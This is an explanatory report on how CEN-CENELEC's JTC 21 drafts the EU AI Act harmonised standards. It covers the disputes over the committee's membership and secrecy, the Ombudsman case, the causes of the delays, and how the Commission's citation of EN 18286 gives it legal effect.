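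The Commission's objection is convincing on the definition of risk. If the quality management and risk management standards defined risk differently, a provider could follow both and still be unsure which risks its procedures had to control. JTC 21's draft on risk management defines risk in terms of harm, as the Act does. It is less clear whether a separate standard was necessary, since a European version of ISO/IEC 42001 with a changed definition and added clauses might have been enough. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, which came out in October 2026. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its procedures, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

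### How JTC 21 writes a draft

Experts draft the standards in working groups. Working Group 2, on "operational aspects", is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its convenor, who runs the meetings, comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents small and medium-sized companies. Working Group 1 advises on strategy. It also hosts a task group on inclusiveness and a forum that tries to keep the standards consistent with one another.

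The groups work by consensus, which in standardisation means general agreement without sustained opposition from any significant interest on important points. A participant who objects to a clause for a good reason can keep the discussion open for a long time, but because unanimity is not required, one dissenter cannot block the text indefinitely.

That way of working probably favours clauses about process. Companies with very different products can agree that a provider should document its limits on acceptable risk, but a specific limit would suit some and exclude others. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, described JTC 21's standards as "procedure- and documentation-oriented". It suggested that a separate benchmarking institute could write more substantive standards and address questions that JTC 21 avoided or answered inadequately.

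Once a working group has finished, the draft goes to public enquiry, and the members of CEN and CENELEC later vote formally on it. Only countries have votes, but the experts' employers can influence the result through the national committees, and a multinational company can seek seats on several of them.

Seven Commission officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers. Five come from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The other two, who deal with cybersecurity and the coordination of digital standards, are less active. The observers attend plenaries, working groups and task groups, where they explain the law and look for problems that would later prevent citation, but they do not draft the standards. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the drafters follow the procedure and the content matches the law's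 essential requirements.

The observers are likely to have more influence than their title suggests, because the AI Office will lead the assessment of the finished standards. An expert who ignores its warning about a clause risks having the whole standard rejected. The Commission partly intended this. When it relied on outside consultants to review standards, problems often emerged only at the end and the standards then needed further revision, so it decided to use its own staff for the AI Act. Their February 2025 review found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

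### Who takes part

Since so much depends on discussion inside the committee, critics have tried to establish who its members are. According to a Corporate Europe Observatory count reported by Euronews (2025) in January, 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54) or consultancies (24), and 9% represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon.

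The committee's own figures differ. On 14 March 2025, its inclusiveness task group sent out a questionnaire about members' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
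|---|---|---|
| Date | Reported in January 2025 | Launched in March 2025 |
| People covered | 143 committee members | Experts in the working groups |
| Who classified them | The campaign group | The committee's own task group, by questionnaire |
| Treatment of consultants | Grouped with companies | No separate group in the published summary; "independents" count towards the non-industry majority |
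| Result | 55% companies and consultancies | More than half civil society, authorities, academics and independents |

The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because much depends on how consultants are classified. A self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire, while a campaign group that suspects the consultant of working for technology companies would count the same person as industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures put 78 of the 143 members in the industry group, including 24 consultants. Moving 7 of those consultants out would reduce the group to 71, just under half. Moving all 24 would leave companies with 38% of the seats.

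Outsiders cannot easily check either classification. The committee's membership list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so anyone counting affiliations has to find them elsewhere. The questionnaire results are on an online platform that requires a login from CEN-CENELEC. The Commission's summary gives neither each group's percentage nor the response rate. If experts from civil society were more willing to answer than those from companies, the results would overstate civil society's share.

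Better data on affiliations would still leave the main question open, which is who shapes the text. A headcount gives the same weight to someone who writes clauses every week and someone who only reads the emails. The Commission's own description of the four EU-funded stakeholder organisations illustrates the difference:

- Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for three of the main standards.
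- ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.
- The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness task group and joins technical discussions in several working groups.
- ECOS, an environmental coalition, appears to follow the work without contributing much to the technical debate.

Other active civil society groups include the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality network Equinet, and Algorithm Audit. To help more stakeholders take part, the inclusiveness task group reviews ETUC's free public *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

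Attending takes money and time, however. A large AI company can pay an employee to follow a single draft for years. On average the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and Small Business Standards €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. This total of about €4.2 million has to cover standards on every subject, from toys to batteries. The organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

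The Commission considers a strong industry presence reasonable. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialist knowledge, much of it held by companies, and companies are also the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for involving industry, but it is weaker where a clause sets how much risk other people should bear, because the companies that know most about the system also gain from a lenient rule.

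### The complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the group argued that the process of writing them should meet the openness requirements that apply to law-making. It also argued that the Commission has a duty to ensure this because it plays a central role in the process.

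The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on new legislation and policy.

CEN and CENELEC's own rules, by contrast, restrict disclosure. Working documents should not leave the organisations that cooperate in the work. When experts use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, their code of conduct also forbids them to reveal, without consent, who else took part or whom those people work for. Such rules may help experts to speak frankly, especially about weaknesses in their employers' products, but they also make it hard for an outsider to find out which company argued for a particular clause.

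In January 2025, the Commission told the group that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies write or how they go about it. The Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had required the Commission to subject their work to "detailed monitoring". In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, which was difficult to reconcile with its earlier statement. It maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies.

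The Commission argued that a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the Court's ruling on public access covers standards cited there but not drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing this material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards, and that EU rules on access to documents therefore required it to refuse.

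The European Ombudsman was not persuaded that the law was so clear. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

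The Commission had also said that it could not provide some of the documents. When the group asked for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, the responsible department answered that it held nothing showing the experts' affiliations, which is consistent with a membership list that does not name employers. It also said that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. That answer is less satisfying, because five AI Office officials have access to the committee's folders on the CEN-CENELEC platform and Commission staff attend the working groups.

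The Commission's case against applying the expert-group rules to JTC 21 was stronger on conflicts of interest than on disclosure. Members of expert groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical expertise. But a disclosure rule would let a company's engineer state an affiliation publicly and keep a seat. The Commission's only comment on publishing the membership and the documents was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

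It also pointed to two safeguards on the result. Any stakeholder can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. After citation, the Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard that does not fully meet the legal requirements. Neither safeguard reveals to outsiders which alternatives the committee considered or why it rejected them.

### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she largely accepted the Commission's account of its own role. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before approval, and that the Commission was working to increase civil society participation.

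She was less satisfied with the secrecy. She stressed that transparency matters in every procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law, including harmonised standards. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions for doing so. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put this request in the headline.

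The decision changes little by itself. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and because she supervises EU institutions, she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish whether the membership of JTC 21 is balanced or whether industry has had too much influence on a particular clause.

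The Commission could act on these suggestions through its standardisation requests. It already uses the current request to make CEN and CENELEC report on participation, and it could try to include a duty to publish affiliations in a future one, although the standards bodies would be free to refuse it. Legislation would bind them more firmly. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which works on open technology. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the changes are meant to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more representation. The Parliament and the Council could add disclosure rules to the proposal, but these would probably come too late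 for most of the standards that JTC 21 is drafting now.

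## Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to adopt the AI Act standards. They approved the first, on quality management, in June 2026, and the others were still in development in late 2026. The deadline explains much of the delay, because it allowed about 23 months for work that normally takes around three years.

Some drafts also fell more than a year behind their own schedules, most likely because the committee had to restructure drafts late and had too few experienced people for the number of projects it had taken on. Unsettled science and the new subject of fundamental rights probably added to the delay, though it is hard to say how much.

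### From draft to published standard

After a working group finishes a draft, the draft must still go through public enquiry, comment resolution, a formal vote and publication. Its prefix changes from "prEN" to "EN" when the standard is finished, so prEN 18286 and EN 18286 are the same quality management standard at different stages.

The enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote, lasts 12 weeks. The one on prEN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including ETUC and Equinet, could also comment, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

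The working group then has to deal with every comment, and this stage has no fixed length. In JTC 21, the project editor proposes an answer to each comment, experts who disagree can ask the group to reconsider, and the group settles disputed points at a meeting. The draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments, and the group scheduled a five-day meeting in London for early March 2026, about six weeks after the enquiry closed.

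National members accept or reject the final text in a formal vote, which usually takes about two months. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 11 June 2026 as the date the vote on EN 18286 closed. It forecast publication for 4 August, but the standard came out in October.

CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* puts the average time for the whole process at 6.1 years, based on 2024 data. On average, the Commission takes 1.7 years to prepare and issue a request. Drafting, including the enquiry and the vote, takes 3.1 years for a harmonised standard that a European committee writes itself. Offering the standard to the Commission and getting it cited takes another 1.2 years.

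Harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC work take longer to draft than others, 4.4 years on average, so JTC 21 probably did not lose time by writing most of its own texts. However, a committee can adopt a finished international standard quickly if it suits the law.

### Planned and actual dates

The 2023 request set April 2025 as the deadline for adopting all the standards. The 2025 request moved it to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were then due to apply. In September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat told EU governments that it expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 (slides published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025).

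In the table below, the planned and actual enquiry dates come from catalogue entries, including CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The status of the other drafts comes from ETUC's newsletters and from *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list by Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

| Standard | Planned | Actual date or latest known status |
|---|---|---|
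| Quality management (EN 18286) | Enquiry from 10 September 2025 | Enquiry from 30 October 2025; approved 11 June 2026; published October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Enquiry from 12 February 2025 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry from 12 February 2025 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
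| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | Adoption by August 2026 | Part of the logging draft until early 2026; separate drafts in development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Adoption by August 2026 | Working group's text due to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Adoption by August 2026 | With the Commission for preview by November 2025; in development in July 2026 |
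| Bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284) | To the Commission by 15 June 2026 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Adoption by August 2026 | In development in July 2026 |

The quality management standard entered enquiry seven weeks late, while those on risk management and logging were about 15 months late. The seven-week figure somewhat understates the delay, because the planned date must come from a revised plan. An enquiry planned for September 2025 could not have led to adoption by April 2025. Even so, the quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only one in the table that CEN and CENELEC approved before the second deadline.

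EN 18286 was approved on 11 June 2026, just under 37 months after the request on 22 May 2023. About 29 of those months passed before the enquiry opened, so most of the time went into producing a draft ready for outsiders to read.

### Whether the risk management standard can be ready by December 2027

EN 18286 took 32 weeks from the start of its enquiry to approval. The risk management draft entered enquiry on 7 May 2026. At the same speed, CEN and CENELEC would approve it around 17 December 2026, 50 weeks before the first high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027.

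The estimate is probably optimistic, because countries collected comments on the draft at different times. Finnish readers had from 10 May to 9 July to comment, according to CEN's *prEN 18228* (2026), but Germany's comment period on the bilingual version ended only on 11 November. If the working group waits for the German comments, the estimate should start from that date. EN 18286 took 20 weeks from the end of its enquiry to approval, and the same interval would put approval of the risk management standard at the end of March 2027.

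After approval, a standard still has to be published and cited by the Commission. EN 18286 came out about four months after its approval, and CEN-CENELEC put the Commission's average citation time at 0.7 years in 2026. The following dates include both delays.

| Step | Counting from the start of the enquiry | Counting from the end of German comments |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 17 December 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
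| Publication | Mid-April 2027 | End of July 2027 |
| Citation | End of December 2027 | Mid-April 2028 |

Either way, companies would have the text before the rules apply but would not yet have the presumption of conformity. They would have four to seven and a half months to put the standard into practice, which is not long for a company that has to set risk criteria, train staff and build a file of test records. The result is similar if the standard is published on 30 March 2027, as CEN-CENELEC's catalogue forecasts. At the average speed, citation would then come on about 11 December 2027, nine days after the rules begin.

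These projections are based on one completed standard, and the real dates could be earlier. When prEN 18286 entered enquiry, its catalogue entry listed a forecast publication date of 31 January 2027, but the standard was published about three months earlier. Commission officials have also followed the AI drafts closely, so they may need less time than usual to assess them.

The drafts on bias and datasets have less time to spare. They were scheduled to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026. The risk management draft reached enquiry about five months after it went to the Commission. If these two drafts met their June date and then kept to the same intervals, they would come out in late October 2027, about five weeks before companies have to comply.

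### How unusual the delay is

Complaints about slow standards extend beyond AI. At a European Parliament committee meeting on 24 March 2026, participants raised concerns that a standard takes eight years on average. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) responded with the 6.1-year figure from the Commission's evaluation and stressed that the Commission shares responsibility for how long standards take.

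A harmonised standard written in Europe takes 3.1 years, or about 37 months, to draft, so the AI standards are not especially slow. EN 18286 took 37 months from request to approval and about 41 to publication. The risk management project formally began on 9 April 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's project entry at DIN. If the standard is published at the end of March 2027 as forecast, it will have taken just under three years.

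The original deadline was unrealistic from the start. It gave the committee 23 months, when even a European standard with no role in legislation takes 2.6 years on average to draft. JTC 21 also had few earlier standards on the subject to copy from. The second deadline, August 2026, was more reasonable for work that had begun in May 2023, but still tight for the risk management project, which would have had 28 months.

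Two cybersecurity cases help show what might be specific to AI. In August 2022 the Commission requested standards on the security of internet-connected radio equipment, such as smart watches and baby monitors. The legal requirements were originally due to apply from August 2024, but the standards did not come out until that month. The Commission had already postponed the requirements by a year to allow for the delay.

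The other case is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. The Commission requested standards for it in February 2025, after the law had passed. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

Laws in other fields have also had to wait for their standards. But the first radio-equipment standards took about 24 months from request to publication and the first Cyber Resilience Act standard about 21, compared with 41 for AI. The security drafters had two advantages over JTC 21. They could build on earlier standards for consumer devices and industrial systems, and the laws they were supporting were already final. Two cases are too few to show how much each advantage helped.

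### Testing the explanations

The secretariat's slides give three reasons for the delay: the standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts are new to drafting standards. Critics and observers also point to the unfinished law, the subject of fundamental rights, and the quality of the drafts. Each explanation implies something about which standards should be late and when the delays should have begun.

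The AI Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, 14 months after the first request for standards. Starting before the law was final probably slowed the committee at first. The risk management project formally started 11 months after the request, and drafters had little reason to settle detailed clauses while the Act's articles were still changing.

When the risk management project began in April 2024, the Parliament had already approved the Act, so the drafters had an almost settled law to work from. They still needed 25 months to reach enquiry, so uncertainty about the law does not explain the later delay.

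One possible cause is that the science is unsettled. Repeated tests of the same AI model can give quite different results, which makes it hard to write requirements for measurement. If this were the main cause, the standards that depend most on measurement should be the most delayed, and some of the dates fit. The quality management standard, which is almost entirely about process, was finished first. The dataset standard has to define metrics for qualities such as representativeness and completeness, and in November 2025 its working draft was still a month away, as was the working draft of the bias standard.

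Uncertainty about how to measure AI behaviour can hardly explain why the draft standard on logging was late. Logging is mostly a matter of engineering, yet its draft reached enquiry about as late as the draft on risk management.

Standards bodies had little experience of turning fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination into technical clauses, and some of the groundwork came late. In October 2025, almost two and a half years after the standards were requested, the consumer organisation ANEC presented a checklist for judging whether the AI standards protect fundamental rights. JTC 21 was still developing a report on assessing impacts on those rights in July 2026.

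The subject matter plausibly delayed some of the standards, but it is a weak explanation for the delay to the programme as a whole. It must have made the risk management draft harder to write, yet the committee still finished EN 18286, whose draft included an annex on consulting people about their rights. It also doesn't explain why the logging standard is late.

Consensus on a standard can be difficult to reach, as with prEN 18286. Experts in its working group spent years on the text and unanimously agreed on a compromise on 14 October 2025, as ETUC reported the following month. The national members then rejected the draft at enquiry because too few members supported it and those members represented too little of the population.

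Repairing the damage took 20 weeks, from the end of the enquiry to approval. That delay is small compared with the 29 months before the enquiry opened. The search for consensus also slows the earlier stages, though its effect there is harder to measure. In November 2025, 19 months after the risk management project began, the working group had only just dealt with the objections to the definitions and general requirements, and was still working through the objections to the risk management process itself.

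One reason the standards are late is that JTC 21 had too few experienced drafters. Many participants had never drafted a standard, so the detailed work fell to a smaller group who knew how. JTC 21 does not lack people, as 195 participants were eligible to answer its spring 2025 survey and 146 did. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, describes a general shortage of standardisation experts.

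That group also had a lot of work. Luxembourg's July 2026 list includes 35 JTC 21 documents in development, far more than the Commission had requested. The working group responsible for logging, transparency and human oversight was also writing a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which is not among the ten requested areas. Early in 2026 it was resolving comments on that standard within weeks of its meetings on the two requested drafts. By July only the ethicists' standard had been published.

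On 30 September 2025, five months after the original deadline, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unconnected with the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. The boards presumably thought that other projects were taking up time the requested standards needed.

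### What the Commission's review changed

The Commission reviewed the draft standards in February 2025, two months before they were supposed to be finished, and found that they still had problems of structure and scope. The risk management and logging standards should have entered enquiry on 12 February, according to their catalogue entries.

Problems of that kind take much longer to correct than an unclear clause. If two standards overlap, their drafters have to agree on which one will cover the subject and then revise both. JTC 21 had planned a single "trustworthiness framework" for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. By November 2025 it had approved new scopes for a framework in two parts. By July 2026 logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate draft. The scope of the risk management standard was also still under revision in February 2026.

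This explanation fits the pattern of delays better than the others. It accounts for why logging was late, since logging was technically fairly simple but formed part of a larger document that the committee kept dividing. It also fits the timing, since the two drafts due to go to enquiry in the month of the review went 15 months late. The evidence is still circumstantial. The European Commission has described the problems only in general terms, and some drafts may have been far from ready anyway.

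The Commission bears some responsibility for the timing. It says the review "clarif[ied] the expectations" it had of the drafts, but by then the committee had been working for 21 months. Officials had already attended meetings and could have raised the structure of the standards sooner. Commission staff also look at each AI draft before its enquiry. The risk management text was complete in December 2025 but entered enquiry in May 2026, and the logging text waited more than four months. Part of that time was spent approving new scopes and completing other formalities, so the Commission's reading cannot account for all of it.

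Early checks may avoid revisions at the end, but CEN and CENELEC are sceptical about the Commission's checks in general. They point out that a European-written standard takes about six months less to draft when it is not meant for citation, and attribute the difference to the additional procedures. Some of the difference may instead come from the content, since companies and regulators are likely to argue harder over a text with legal consequences.

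### The option to skip the formal vote

By autumn 2025 the technical boards had decided the normal procedure was too slow. At a meeting on 14–16 October they adopted emergency measures to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the two main changes.

If the national members vote in favour of a draft at enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 must then immediately start preparing the next version, which takes the comments into account. The boards also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.

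Some JTC 21 experts objected. ETUC's newsletter does not list their concerns, but the risks are fairly clear. A country may vote for a draft it considers broadly acceptable and still find serious errors in it. Under the emergency rule, those errors would remain in the published standard. If the Commission cited the standard, companies could gain legal protection by following a clause the committee already intended to correct. The rule also weakens the public enquiry as a safeguard, because comments would come too late to affect the first version.

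Another problem is that the small drafting group could give the best-resourced participants more control over the text. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary. The committee's chair wrote an implementation plan to address the experts' concerns.

The case for the shortcut is reasonable. An imperfect standard may be more useful than none to a company that has to comply by a fixed date, and the shortcut would have saved most of the 20 weeks that EN 18286 needed for comment resolution and the formal vote.

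CEN and CENELEC could not use it for EN 18286, because the draft failed its enquiry vote. The working group had to deal with the 1,288 comments before the members voted again. If a few more countries had voted yes in January, most of those comments could have waited for a second edition. The result suggests that national members were willing to insist on changes despite the time pressure, at least for the first standard.

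The drafting group may have done more to speed up the work. The risk management text was ready two months after the October decision, and in February 2026 ETUC reported that work on the standards had "accelerated significantly" since December. Some of these drafts were probably nearly finished already. Either way, the package did not achieve its main aim. The catalogue's forecast dates for risk management and logging are both in 2027.

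### The proposal to cut six years to four

The Commission published its proposed replacement for Regulation 1025/2012 on 6 October 2026. It estimates that the new regulation would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026; EUbusiness).

The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission may write common specifications itself. It would let companies use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while a full standard is being prepared. The Commission could make more use of technical specifications written outside the official system, and other organisations could contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. Standards that support EU law would be free to read.

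The target is ambitious. On average, requests and citations together currently take 2.9 years, and drafting takes 3.1. If drafting got no faster, requests and citations would have to shrink to about 11 months combined to meet the target. The Commission can make some of that reduction itself, and has already cut its citation time from 0.9 to 0.7 years. The remaining savings would have to come from the committees or from using documents that others have already written.

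Even the four-year target would not have been fast enough for the AI Act. The Commission had a draft of its AI request in December 2022, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) expected the Commission to cite EN 18286 later in 2026, about four years after that draft. The first AI standard has therefore moved at roughly the speed the Commission hopes to make normal, but still missed its original deadline by more than a year. Interim documents would probably have helped more. With suitable safeguards, companies might have been able to rely on the risk management draft that was complete in December 2025.

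Reactions have been mixed. Adach argues that the current regulation has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, especially software, and expects open-source developers to benefit from the change. According to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the president of SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized companies, said that citing outside specifications could give them legal certainty sooner.

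SMEunited, Small Business Standards and the European Builders Confederation also have reservations about the proposal. They fear that it would limit their representatives to working on standards the Commission has requested, and that the cost of free access could reduce the money available for small companies' experts. They want common specifications and newly designated organisations to remain a last resort, because wider use could fragment the system. In December, in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the three groups called for stronger representation of small companies.

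The disagreement over new organisations matters most for a field like AI, where specialist bodies could bring in people who understand AI evaluation but would never join a national standards committee. Orgalim, in its position on the revision, opposed any increase in the number of official European standards organisations, arguing that industry does not have enough experts to take part in them all. JTC 21's experience supports that concern, since it had almost 200 participants and still had to rely on a small group to finish its most delayed drafts. Additional bodies would therefore speed up the work only if they brought in new drafters.

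## How a finished standard gains legal effect

Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, companies can buy and follow it, but it gives them no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, or can withhold the presumption from part of the text. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to be cited, with effect from 14 October 2026.

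### The Commission's review

Regulation 1025/2012 requires the European Commission to cite a harmonised standard "without delay" if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) sets out three steps for officials to decide whether it does.

Officials begin with formalities. They check that the standard answers a Commission request, and they look for concerns about who could take part in the drafting and for any sign that a government or the Parliament objects. They also check the standard's normative references, which are the other documents a company has to apply to comply with it. These documents, and any others they depend on, must be final and publicly available.

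This check could delay some of the AI standards, because their subjects overlap. A quality management system has to include risk management, for example, and the standard on risk management is unfinished. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, part of which appears in CEN's catalogue entry, avoided the problem by having no normative references.

In the second step, officials identify which legal requirements the standard is meant to cover and which clauses cover them. If they cannot tell, they stop, and the drafters have to amend the text.

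In the third step, officials assess the standard's substance, recording whether it sufficiently satisfies each legal requirement, taking into account the law, the Commission's request and the state of the art. If it does not, the Commission refuses to cite the standard and will reassess it only after the drafters have changed it.

For the AI Act, the AI Office does this work with support from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Office uses the checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC.

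A positive result means that officials have "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty" that the standard satisfies the law. According to the guidance, a review under health and safety legislation does not replace a proper risk assessment. Officials can judge whether the steps in a risk management standard correspond to Article 9, but their approval is weak evidence that the steps will make a particular AI system safe.

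### The annex that links clauses to the law

An annex at the back of the standard, usually called Annex Z, identifies the legal requirements that the standard's clauses are intended to cover, while the main text remains a neutral technical document. In the draft of EN 18286, Annex ZA sets out the standard's relationship to the AI Act.

The table matches the draft's headings by subject with some of the duties in Article 17 to show roughly how such a mapping works. Only the annex in the final standard counts for legal purposes.

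| Duty in Article 17 | Clause of the October 2025 draft on the same subject |
|---|---|
| Have a strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance |
| Set out who is accountable | 5.3 Roles, responsibility, and authorities |
| Test and validate the system | 8.4 Verification and validation |
| Manage data | 8.5 Data management |
| Monitor the product after sale | 9.4 Post-market monitoring |
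| Report serious incidents | 9.5 Reporting serious incidents |

The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability, which Article 17 does not mention. A standard may contain such extra material, but officials have to check that the standard does not present it as a legal requirement. Otherwise a company might think it had to follow the clause to obtain the presumption.

### Full citation, restricted citation and refusal

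If the review is positive, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. It can add a notice that limits the standard's legal effect, which is useful when one part of an otherwise sound standard is flawed.

The Commission did this with EN 18031, the three-part standard on the security of internet-connected radio equipment. It cited all three parts in January 2025, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138, with several restrictions:

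- The standard allowed products that let users go without a password. The Commission withheld the presumption from products with that option.
- For toys and childcare equipment, some of the permitted methods of access control did not guarantee that a parent or guardian was in control. The presumption does not apply where that control is missing.
- For equipment that handles money, the Commission found the criteria for secure software updates insufficient and excluded them.

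A manufacturer whose baby monitor works without a password could still sell it, but would normally have to bring in an outside assessment body. If the manufacturer made the password compulsory, and no other restriction applied, it could keep the presumption of conformity and assess the product itself. The restriction thus worked much like an additional requirement, although the Commission had not changed the text of the standard.

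This technique could fix a specific fault in an AI standard, such as a clause on logging that let providers delete records too soon. It would help less if officials concluded that the risk management standard needed to set limits on risk. They could withhold the presumption from the clause on risk criteria, but providers would lose legal protection on the point where they are least sure what the law requires. The Commission also says it is not allowed to interfere in a standard's technical content, so it could not use a restriction to add the missing limits.

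Refusal would be worse for companies, at least in the short term. They could still follow the standard, but they would have to show in some other way that they met the law. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that if it found a finished AI standard unsatisfactory, it would reconsider writing common specifications itself.

### Objections by governments and the Parliament

A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it believes a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal ends the presumption but does not ban products made to the standard, whose makers can still show compliance by other means.

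The procedure is a limited safeguard. A company, a trade union or a person harmed by an AI system cannot start it and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. The Commission also rules on the objection, so it may judge a standard that its own officials recently approved. Under the 2016 guidance, officials should find defects before citation and not rely on later objections. This is sensible because companies may have built their procedures around the standard by the time an objection is made.

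### The citation of EN 18286

Sources differ on the legal status of EN 18286, mainly because they describe it at different dates. CEN's catalogue entry lists the standard as "Not Harmonized", but the entry describes its status before publication. It also lists the standard as "Not Published", and the latest event it records is the close of the vote on 11 June 2026.

EN 18286 now has legal effect because the Commission has cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July. The tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists it as in force from 14 October, following the publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

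The standard came out in July 2026, seven weeks after its approval, and was cited about 11 weeks later, in October. That wait for citation was less than a third of CEN-CENELEC's average of 0.7 years. European Parliament Research mistakenly gives the citation month as the month of publication, which would put publication four months after approval.

Given these dates, the Commission may cite the risk management standard before the first high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027. The projection that it would cite the standard only after that date assumed slower publication and an average citation time. EN 18286 took 18 weeks from approval to citation. If the risk management standard took the same time, the Commission would cite it between late April and early August 2027.

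That may be too hopeful, because it relies on a single case that was probably easier than most. The draft of EN 18286 had no normative references for officials to check, and the Commission had already studied Article 17 closely when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001. The risk management standard also covers a more contentious subject. Still, citation before December 2027 now looks achievable if the national members approve the text by spring.

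Companies that must comply with Article 17 have more than 13 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the date the first high-risk rules apply. They should read the Commission's decision as well as the standard, because any restrictions would appear in the decision.

### What the presumption leaves uncovered

A cited standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements it covers. Following EN 18286 therefore creates no presumption that a provider's hiring software meets Article 9 on risk or Article 10 on data, even though the quality management system the standard covers must include procedures for managing both.

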